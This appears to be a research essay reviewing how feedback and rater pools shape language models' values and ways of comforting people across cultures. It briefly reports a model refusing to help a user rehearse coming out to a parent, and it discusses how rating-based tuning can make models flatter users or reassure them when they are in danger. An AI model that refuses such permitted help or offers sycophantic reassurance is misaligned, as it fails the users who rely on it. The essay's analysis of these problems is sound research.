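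No model was as varied as people overall, and preference tuning was associated with a further loss of variety. On the colour task, people scored 15.82 on a measure of how much individuals differ from one another, and the models scored about 0.5 lower with tuning, a drop that is statistically clear but small compared with the human score. Four of the five tuned models had learned from AI feedback and one from human feedback, so a shortage of human raters could have contributed. But the study did not compare versions of the same model tuned on each kind of feedback, and colour associations are not emotional values.

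### Example answers and ratings

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked four Llama and Qwen models through tuning to find out when their values changed. They asked the models 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed a small Llama model's answers about immigration, though neither of the two datasets used was meant to teach a view on it. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca instead, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by only one point but the supportive share by 15. In the parts of the datasets that concerned such subjects, 72% of WildChat's answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

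Preference tuning then had less effect, whether it used Anthropic's human feedback or UltraFeedback, an AI feedback dataset. The researchers call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them. With UltraFeedback, supportive answers about climate change rose by 20 points under one algorithm and 27 under another. Still, the overall result suggests that replacing human raters with a model affects opinions less than the choice of example answers does.

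Human feedback may matter more for emotion. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets usually took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone or style. Raters therefore had little chance to express a view on immigration, but they could still reward a warm reply over a cool one. Comfort depends heavily on tone, so ratings could change how a model consoles people even if they hardly affect its opinions.

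To test how ratings affect a model, the researchers created pairs of replies that took opposite positions. They tuned models as if raters always preferred the supportive reply, then reversed every choice. This resembles changing the raters while keeping the starting model and candidate replies the same. With DPO, the original choices raised supportive answers about immigration by 53 points, and the reversed choices moved the model partway towards opposition. With PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF, neither set of choices changed support by more than two points. An experiment could therefore show no effect from changing the raters simply because its tuning method kept the model close to where it started.

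### Mixing the opinions of two groups

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the opinions in the training data. They selected American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They then created 11 training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They trained three models that had only been pretrained, using supervised fine-tuning alone or followed by DPO, by another form of reinforcement learning, or by both.

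A group's share of the training answers clearly affected the models. The models' leanings carried over less strongly to questions not covered in training. On covered questions, tuning tended to exaggerate the imbalance. If Democrats supplied 70% of the answers, for example, more than 70% of the model's partisan answers would match theirs. The exaggeration shrank when the models reasoned before answering. This is good causal evidence that an underrepresented group can lose influence over a model, at least when its opinions differ from the majority's.

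Adding the missing opinions later did not always help. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture of opposing answers removed an existing preference. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the model close to its original leaning, and shifting an extreme leaning required a clear majority of opposing answers. So even if missing feedback caused a misfit, collecting ratings from the missing population may not reduce it.

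The labels in this experiment came from surveys, so nobody compared replies or judged the finished models. Each group also had a single correct answer to every question, whereas people who want comfort may accept several kinds of reply. That would make their feedback less one-sided and its effect smaller.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied tact, which is closer to emotion, in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They gave models a speaker's honest rating of a cake and had them choose what the speaker would tell the baker. People who want to be both kind and informative often speak indirectly, for instance by calling a one-star cake "not amazing". The researchers used the models' choices to estimate how much weight a model gives to being informative and to being kind.

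Researchers tuned eight versions, one for each combination of two starting models, two feedback datasets (Anthropic's human feedback and UltraFeedback) and two algorithms. The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or algorithm, and the largest changes came in the first quarter of training.

This result is evidence against a large effect of raters, but it does not show that pretraining was responsible. Both starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the differences between them could come partly from earlier feedback. The PPO versions also used the same ready-made reward model with both datasets, which would have reduced the influence of each dataset's own ratings.

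### Whose opinions reward models reward

If raters' values enter a model through its reward model, the reward model's scores should reflect them. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to 493 of the Pew survey questions. It converted each model's scores into a distribution of answers and compared that with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

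The reward models differed considerably in how well they fitted people overall, but the order of the groups, ranked by fit, tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings. The models fitted Southerners and people with less formal education best, and people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well. Describing a group in the prompt did not reliably improve the fit.

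These groups are closer to those that models with pretraining only fitted best than to the liberal, educated and wealthy Americans whom OpenAI's tuned models resembled. The seven reward models produced similar rankings even though they learned from different feedback. Some used ratings by OpenAssistant's volunteers, while others, such as Starling, used judgments by GPT-4. Shared features of their pretraining text may therefore explain more of the pattern than their raters do. But the study covers older, mostly small models and political or social opinions, and a reward model that scores a group's opinion highly may not give a high score to that group's way of comforting people.

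### When a model supplies the feedback

AI feedback is the extreme case of missing human feedback, because a model judges the replies and no human population rates them. The values come instead from the people who wrote the principles and from the judge model's own pretraining, example answers and human raters.

Principles often leave much to the judge. According to Murthy and colleagues, UltraFeedback was designed to improve instruction following, truthfulness and honesty. These goals do not determine whether a reply to a student who has failed an exam should begin with comfort or a study plan, so the judge's leanings can decide.

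Some of those leanings go back to pretraining. Christian and colleagues found that Gemma emphasised communion and Llama emphasised agency even in versions that had received no tuning. Reward models built on Gemma also ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, while those built on Llama favoured authority and fairness. A gap between the two families remained even after another team trained reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method may have helped preserve it. Two laboratories that gave the same principles to different judge models could therefore get different feedback about comfort.

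An AI judge can also favor some countries over others. Ryan and colleagues tested the Starling reward model, which was trained on GPT-4's rankings. They used 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag, and recorded how highly the model scored answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking of countries correlated with Americans' opinions in Gallup polls, at 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023. Starling could have learned to prefer Canada to Iraq without any human rater expressing that preference in its preference data, because GPT-4 could have learned American opinions from its training text or from the people who rated its replies.

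Yet the language model tuned with this reward model did not reproduce its ranking of countries. Its answers stayed close to those of Mistral, its base model. The researchers suggest that such questions seldom came up during tuning, so the reward model could not influence the answers. Likewise, a judge's ideas about grief may have little effect if few tuning prompts involve bereaved users.

One model's values can reach another through training examples as well as through its use as a judge. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the output of models with known leanings. The smaller models acquired those leanings even though the tasks included no explicit opinion questions. A developer who uses another model's replies as examples could therefore import its emotional habits too.

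Researchers could separate the effect of the judge from that of the principles by having several judges apply several sets of principles to the same replies. Rewriting the principles would do little if the choices changed mainly with the judge, but who wrote them would matter a great deal if the choices changed mainly with the principles.

### Whether left-out populations fare worst

The shift away from Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinions fits the prediction that populations missing from the rater pool fare worse. But agreement with German and Australian opinions did not fall relative to agreement with American ones, although nothing suggests that Germans and Australians supplied much of the feedback. They may have wanted much the same replies as the raters.

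Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models overstate European Americans' closeness and friendliness. This is harder to reconcile with the prediction, because a simple lack of American data cannot explain it.

A general push towards warm, agreeable replies might explain the misfit. Anthropic and OpenAssistant asked for politeness in their guidelines, and the raters in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study scored models' reassuring replies highly for empathy. Training that rewards an assistant for being friendly could also make it describe people as friendlier than they are. The cause would then be the feedback the assistant received rather than feedback it lacked. Adding raters who also like warmth would not fix this, and the people worst served would be those who value reserve, including many in well-represented populations.

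The evidence that missing feedback causes the misfit is indirect. The supportive slant of Alpaca's example answers shows that models can pick up agreeableness before anyone rates their replies, but supporting a policy is different from being warm. Training on WildChat made models more neutral instead. The models could also have learned to associate emotional expression with closeness during pretraining. Giving the same survey to models before and after tuning would help to show which explanation is right.

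*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compares versions of Gemma, OLMo and Qwen before and after tuning, and finds that tuning amplified expressions of distress in Gemma. Models with only pretraining do not respond naturally to chat prompts, so the researchers supplied the beginning of a reply and measured the emotion in the continuation. The supplied text ended either after 20 tokens (words or parts of words) or where emotional language first appeared. The result is direct evidence that tuning can change emotional tone, but it concerns emotions the model expresses about its own situation, not how well it responds to users' feelings.

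### An experiment to isolate the raters

Ali and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the raters, but they used a model to judge the results. In a fuller experiment, researchers could recruit raters in Mexico and the United States and show them the same varied, equally well-written replies to messages about grief, failure, pride and loneliness. Both groups would be told to choose the reply they would want themselves, and would make the same number of choices. Raters would read in their own language, using checked translations. The researchers would then tune two copies of the same model, one on each group's choices.

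New participants from both countries would discuss their own problems with the models and compare replies without knowing which model wrote them. Let m be the share of Mexican judges' choices that go to the model tuned on Mexican feedback, and a the share of American judges' choices that go to the one tuned on American feedback. The average advantage of having one's own population among the raters is

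(m + a) / 2 − 50%

If m is 60% and a is 55%, the advantage is 7.5 percentage points. If m is 60% and a is 40%, the advantage is zero, because both populations prefer the model tuned on Mexican feedback to the same degree. Mexican raters would have produced a better model for both populations, perhaps because they rated more carefully. The result would not show that each population needs its own feedback.

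Tuning two models on separate halves of the same country's ratings would show how much models differ by chance. Repeating the experiment with another starting model and another tuning method would show whether pretraining or the algorithm matters more than the raters. Tuning another copy on AI feedback would show what happens without human raters.

The experiment would need many judges to detect a small effect. If the true preference were 55%, researchers would need about 780 comparisons in each country, each by a different person, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from an even split at the usual 5% significance level.

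## Whether models should give each population the responses it prefers

Even if an experiment showed that Mexican and American users each prefer a model tuned on feedback from their own country, the developer would still have to decide whether to give each population the model it prefers. A reply that people like may not help them, and the members of a population do not all like the same reply.

### When a comforting reply does harm

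A woman might tell an assistant that her husband reads her messages and has started deciding which friends she can see, hoping to hear that he acts out of love and that every marriage has hard years. That reply would calm her tonight, and she would probably rate it highly, but it would also make it easier for her to stay with a man who is isolating her. If most raters in her community would choose the same reassurance, a model tuned on their choices could fit the community's emotional values and still harm her.

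Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, warn that a health assistant could similarly learn to say what comforts patients in the moment rather than what helps them over time. People's choices can also conflict with what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from PRISM, whose participants asked for truthfulness more often than anything else. Twelve replies contained factual claims, nine of those had at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes.

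Her emotional values still matter to how the model answers. It can speak respectfully about her marriage, avoid ordering her to leave and acknowledge that she loves her husband. It should also tell her that his behaviour is a warning sign and that she can get confidential help. Manner and substance are not always this easy to separate, because someone who puts family duty above personal safety may reject the developer's idea of what would help.

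Developers can misjudge needs too. One respondent in the study by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale described a model that refused to help them practise coming out to a transphobic parent. The developers may have meant the refusal to prevent harm, but it denied the user a chance to rehearse a painful conversation. Researchers would have to follow people for weeks or months to find out what helps, because a rating given straight after a reply measures only how it felt to read.

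A man in Mexico City whose father has just died may find effusive sympathy tiring and want help with the paperwork, even if many people around him value open warmth. A developer could measure the average Mexican preference perfectly and still give him the wrong reply, just as separate rewards for secular and religious users failed those who disagreed with their own group. His wish endangers nobody, unlike the woman's wish for reassurance, so there is little reason to override it.

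### What a narrow rater pool gets wrong

Whether a narrow rater pool is a defect depends on the raters' role. Coyne's three roles lead to different answers, partly because evidence can concern either facts or a community's views.

| What raters do | Whom to recruit | Problem with a narrow pool |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | None, if they copy the designers accurately |
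| Give evidence about facts, such as what causes harm | People with relevant knowledge or experience | It may miss harms that outsiders do not foresee |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | It may misreport what the community thinks |
| Exercise authority on the public's behalf | A random, representative sample | It has no standing to decide for everyone else |

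By the first standard, OpenAI did nothing wrong by choosing InstructGPT raters who agreed with its researchers. The same choice would be a serious flaw in a project that claimed to represent the public. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution and warns that it can make developers seem less responsible for a model's behaviour than they are.

Two of Coyne's arguments apply to how a model should comfort people. He argues that designers may largely decide whether a model sounds excited or neutral, since they own the product and its style affects their reputation. But he also says that whether a tone is culturally appropriate depends on what a community believes or values, which calls for evidence from that community. The second argument seems stronger for replies to grief, because owning an assistant gives a company a reason to choose its voice but does not help the company know whether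 a widow in Ghana will find that voice cold.

The reply to the woman whose husband isolates her raises several of these questions. People who have survived abuse, or who work with survivors, can give evidence about whether reassurance would leave her in danger. People from her community can say which wording would seem respectful. Reasonable people disagree about how hard a model should press an adult who does not want advice, so a representative public body has a better claim to decide that than either group.

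Coyne therefore recommends splitting feedback into separate dimensions, each with suitable raters, instructions and ways of combining judgments. This would cost more than asking one pool of raters which reply is better. The developer would also have to decide how much each dimension counts when they conflict, though a single overall rating already includes a hidden weighting.

### Whether raters have settled preferences

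All of this assumes that a rating reflects something stable about the person who gave it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it often does not. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and form other opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues expect this to happen with emotional support, among other subjects.

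The researchers looked for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same PRISM participant. In 136 of the 683 pairs they found, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers think such swings occur because people have no real preference about a greeting. But PRISM participants rated several models' opening replies side by side, so the same reply may also have scored differently because the alternatives were better or worse.

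For the consequences of inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues turned to PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They sorted the prompts into themes and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance for the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other raters did. Removing the high-inconsistency raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

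That figure shows how much the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters were more reliable. Suppose a rater gives 20 to a question about how burglars choose houses and 95 to a request for help with a burglary. This distinction is sensible, but it raises the rater's ratio because both prompts concern theft. A rater who gives both prompts 95 looks more consistent. Filtering may therefore have removed careful or lenient judgments along with random ones.

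The researchers also simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reached a different majority verdict than panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

Repeating questions is a cheap way to find unstable ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. With emotional support, however, people's answers may change because they want something different. A widow might want company in the week of the funeral and help with her finances a month later, and a developer who discarded her ratings as inconsistent would lose useful information.

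Consistent ratings can also mislead. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, so each could rate consistently while judging a different quality. If raters in different countries tend to interpret the word differently, a developer could mistake this for a difference in emotional values, as with differences in how they use rating scales.

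### What people ask for in their own words

Open-ended questions avoid some of these problems because people can explain what they mean. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the 1,500 PRISM answers by the values they mentioned. Respondents asked for truthfulness most often (49%), but they meant different things by it. Some wanted an expert consensus with sources, while others wanted every side presented, or unpopular views.

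About 23% made requests that fell into a category combining helpfulness, friendship and love, ranging from plain requests for a helpful AI to one for answers with as much "affection as possible". People disagreed much more about whether an AI should seem human. Of the 229 who raised it, 57% were in favour, 33% were against and 10% had mixed feelings, so a single degree of warmth would displease many of them. One wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way", while another found a humanlike AI "very creepy".

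In requests for warmth, the researchers highlight differences by gender and education rather than region. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for helpfulness, friendship and love, and people with a graduate or professional degree were 8.8 points less likely to do so. Regionally, Latin Americans were less likely to ask for truthfulness, and people in Nordic countries were more likely to ask for customisation. The researchers had no prior hypotheses and tested many combinations, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

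These answers also reflect what came to mind more than the full range of what people want. The median participant spent 13 minutes on the whole survey, and someone who takes politeness for granted may not think to request it. The respondents were English-speaking online workers, with few from the Global South. Two people who independently coded the same answers agreed only moderately on which values those answers contained. The study is good evidence that people want conflicting things from AI, but a weak basis for deciding which responses any one country should get.

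### One standard for everyone

A developer could give everyone the same kind of response. This requires no information about a user's nationality or religion, and outsiders can check it more easily than a system that behaves differently for each person. It also protects the woman in the controlling marriage, as long as the model warns people of danger even when they would rather not hear it.

The case for a common standard is much weaker for matters of style. Someone has to decide how warm the standard reply is, and a majority vote would give the man in Mexico City sympathy he does not want. A narrow standard is easier to defend. It can require honesty about danger and forbid encouraging self-harm everywhere, without requiring every reply to be cheerful, formal or affectionate.

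### A default for each group

When users do not say what comfort they want, a model needs a default. If most people in a country prefer quiet sympathy, a quiet default will suit more of them than an exuberant one. A model can base this default on the language of the conversation, without asking about religion or ethnicity. However, it cannot tell from Spanish alone whether a user is in Madrid or Mexico City, let alone what kind of comfort that person likes.

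Finer distinctions between populations require more personal data. A developer that wanted separate defaults for Catholics and Muslims would have to ask about religion or infer it, and some users could be in danger if that information leaked. Even with a correct label, the model may rely on a stereotype.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested how models respond to such labels. They had 23 open models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments, with and without a description of the person whose view the model should take. They then compared the models' ratings with those of people who fitted the description.

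Without a description, the models matched White and college-educated people best. Adding one barely changed the average match for instruction-tuned models, but it improved the match for White people and men and worsened it for Black people, Asian people and women. The paper summarises this as a benefit to majority groups at the expense of minorities. The education results fit that summary less well, because descriptions improved the match for people with only a high-school education and worsened it for those with graduate degrees.

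The losses were largest for offensiveness. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black person moved its ratings about 0.3 points further from Black people's ratings on the five-point scale. The table, which uses the same scale, shows why. If the model represented a group accurately, its average rating would shift by about as much as the group's average differs from everyone else's.

| Group in the description | How far the group's ratings differ from the overall average | How far the description moved the model |
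|---|---|---|
| Black people | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Asian people | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| White people | −0.07 | −0.10 |

Women found the comments no more offensive than people in general did, but the models predicted that they would. For Black people, the models predicted a difference in the right direction but exaggerated it. Larger models were no better at this. Models without instruction tuning improved for every group when given a description, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning contributes to the problem.

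The human ratings are noisy because each text had only about six raters across all groups. The study also had models rate texts rather than comfort people. Even so, a model that wrongly predicts that women are quicker to take offence could plausibly also predict that they always want sympathy before advice.

More detailed descriptions do not solve the problem. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available traits with five small open models. The models usually agreed with people most when given one to three traits, and never when given all of them. This is partly because eight traits form 28 pairs but only one full set, so the best pair had many more chances to score well. But for most models, the full set did significantly worse than the best combination at judging toxicity.

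One task was to predict the emotion a person would feel. Stating the person's age raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points and Qwen's by 3.8, while every demographic description made Gemma and DeepSeek less accurate. A developer therefore cannot assume that a demographic description that helps one model will help another. The developer would need to test each model against people from the group concerned, preferably on the replies users actually receive.

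### Adaptation to the individual

If a model learns from the person it is talking to, the man in Mexico City can say that he wants help with the paperwork and get it, whether or not other Mexicans would want the same. In the open-ended answers, 12% of respondents asked for customisation, which included different behaviour in different settings as well as replies tailored to a person. About 1% explicitly rejected personalisation, and one of them said that an AI should not change its behaviour "based on its interactions with me".

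To adapt to a user across conversations, an assistant needs a record of what the user has said. People talk to assistants about illness, money and marriage, so this record may be more sensitive than any demographic label. The woman whose husband reads her messages would be at particular risk if the assistant stored her doubts where he could find them. She may be safer with an assistant that asks what she needs in each conversation and keeps no record.

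Adapting a model to each user also risks flattery. If the model learns from a user's ratings, each high score she gives for reassurance teaches it to reassure her again. Separate defaults for each country could give her the wrong reply because her neighbours prefer it, but individual adaptation could do so more reliably because it follows her own preferences. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate, a trade-off that a user who asks for more warmth may not know about.

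These problems are a reason to limit adaptation, but they do not rule it out. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a proposal called "personalisation within bounds", which lets users adjust a model within certain community rules. The user could choose the tone, length and amount of advice, while the rules would stop the model from hiding a serious danger. Group averages could still inform the model's first guess, but it should abandon that guess as soon as the user wants something else. This combination serves both the woman and the man better than any of the three policies alone, though someone has to set the limits.

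### Letting the public set the rules

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. The two organizations aimed for a sample roughly representative of US adults in age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on rules or added their own using Polis, an online platform for public deliberation.

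Anthropic trained a model on principles chosen by the public and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the public model's performance as equivalent or superior, which suggests that public input doesn't have to make a model worse. But it objects that the process was a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The participants also had no obvious authority over users outside the United States.

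OpenAI recruited more widely for *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between five and 20 prompts and ranked four possible replies to each. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all participants had to read English. The company then compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

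The agreement gives some support to a common standard, but it depends on which prompts OpenAI chose and how the model interpreted the document. An average can also hide a group that disagrees much more often. OpenAI acknowledges that some disagreements reveal cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone", and suggests it could define several defaults in future.

Participants' rankings influenced the rules, but OpenAI made the final decisions. It adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes included new guidelines for generating political content. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. In Coyne's terms, the participants served more as evidence than as authorities. OpenAI's *Our approach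 to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

In the project, OpenAI tried two ways of turning participants' answers into rules, one led by a researcher and one fully automated. In one conversation, the researcher recognised that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. A company that collects feedback from many more people will find it harder to have researchers read the answers, and may lose insights like this.

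OpenAI points out that participants also judged replies without weighing side effects such as emotional reliance on the model. This is a serious gap for rules about comfort, because people might vote for a chatbot that is always affectionate, then change their minds after learning that some users withdraw from their friends. A better process would give participants evidence about such effects and time to discuss it. Participants could then consider cases like the controlling marriage, where a general rule to be kind does not settle how the model should respond.

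Recruitment would remain difficult. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that some of the teams it funded found online recruits to be more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic people tended to be more supportive of how models behave. Most teams also struggled to reach people with poor access to digital technology. A public process that recruits online could therefore give people who already like using AI assistants the most influence over an assistant's manner, which was also a weakness of early rater pools.
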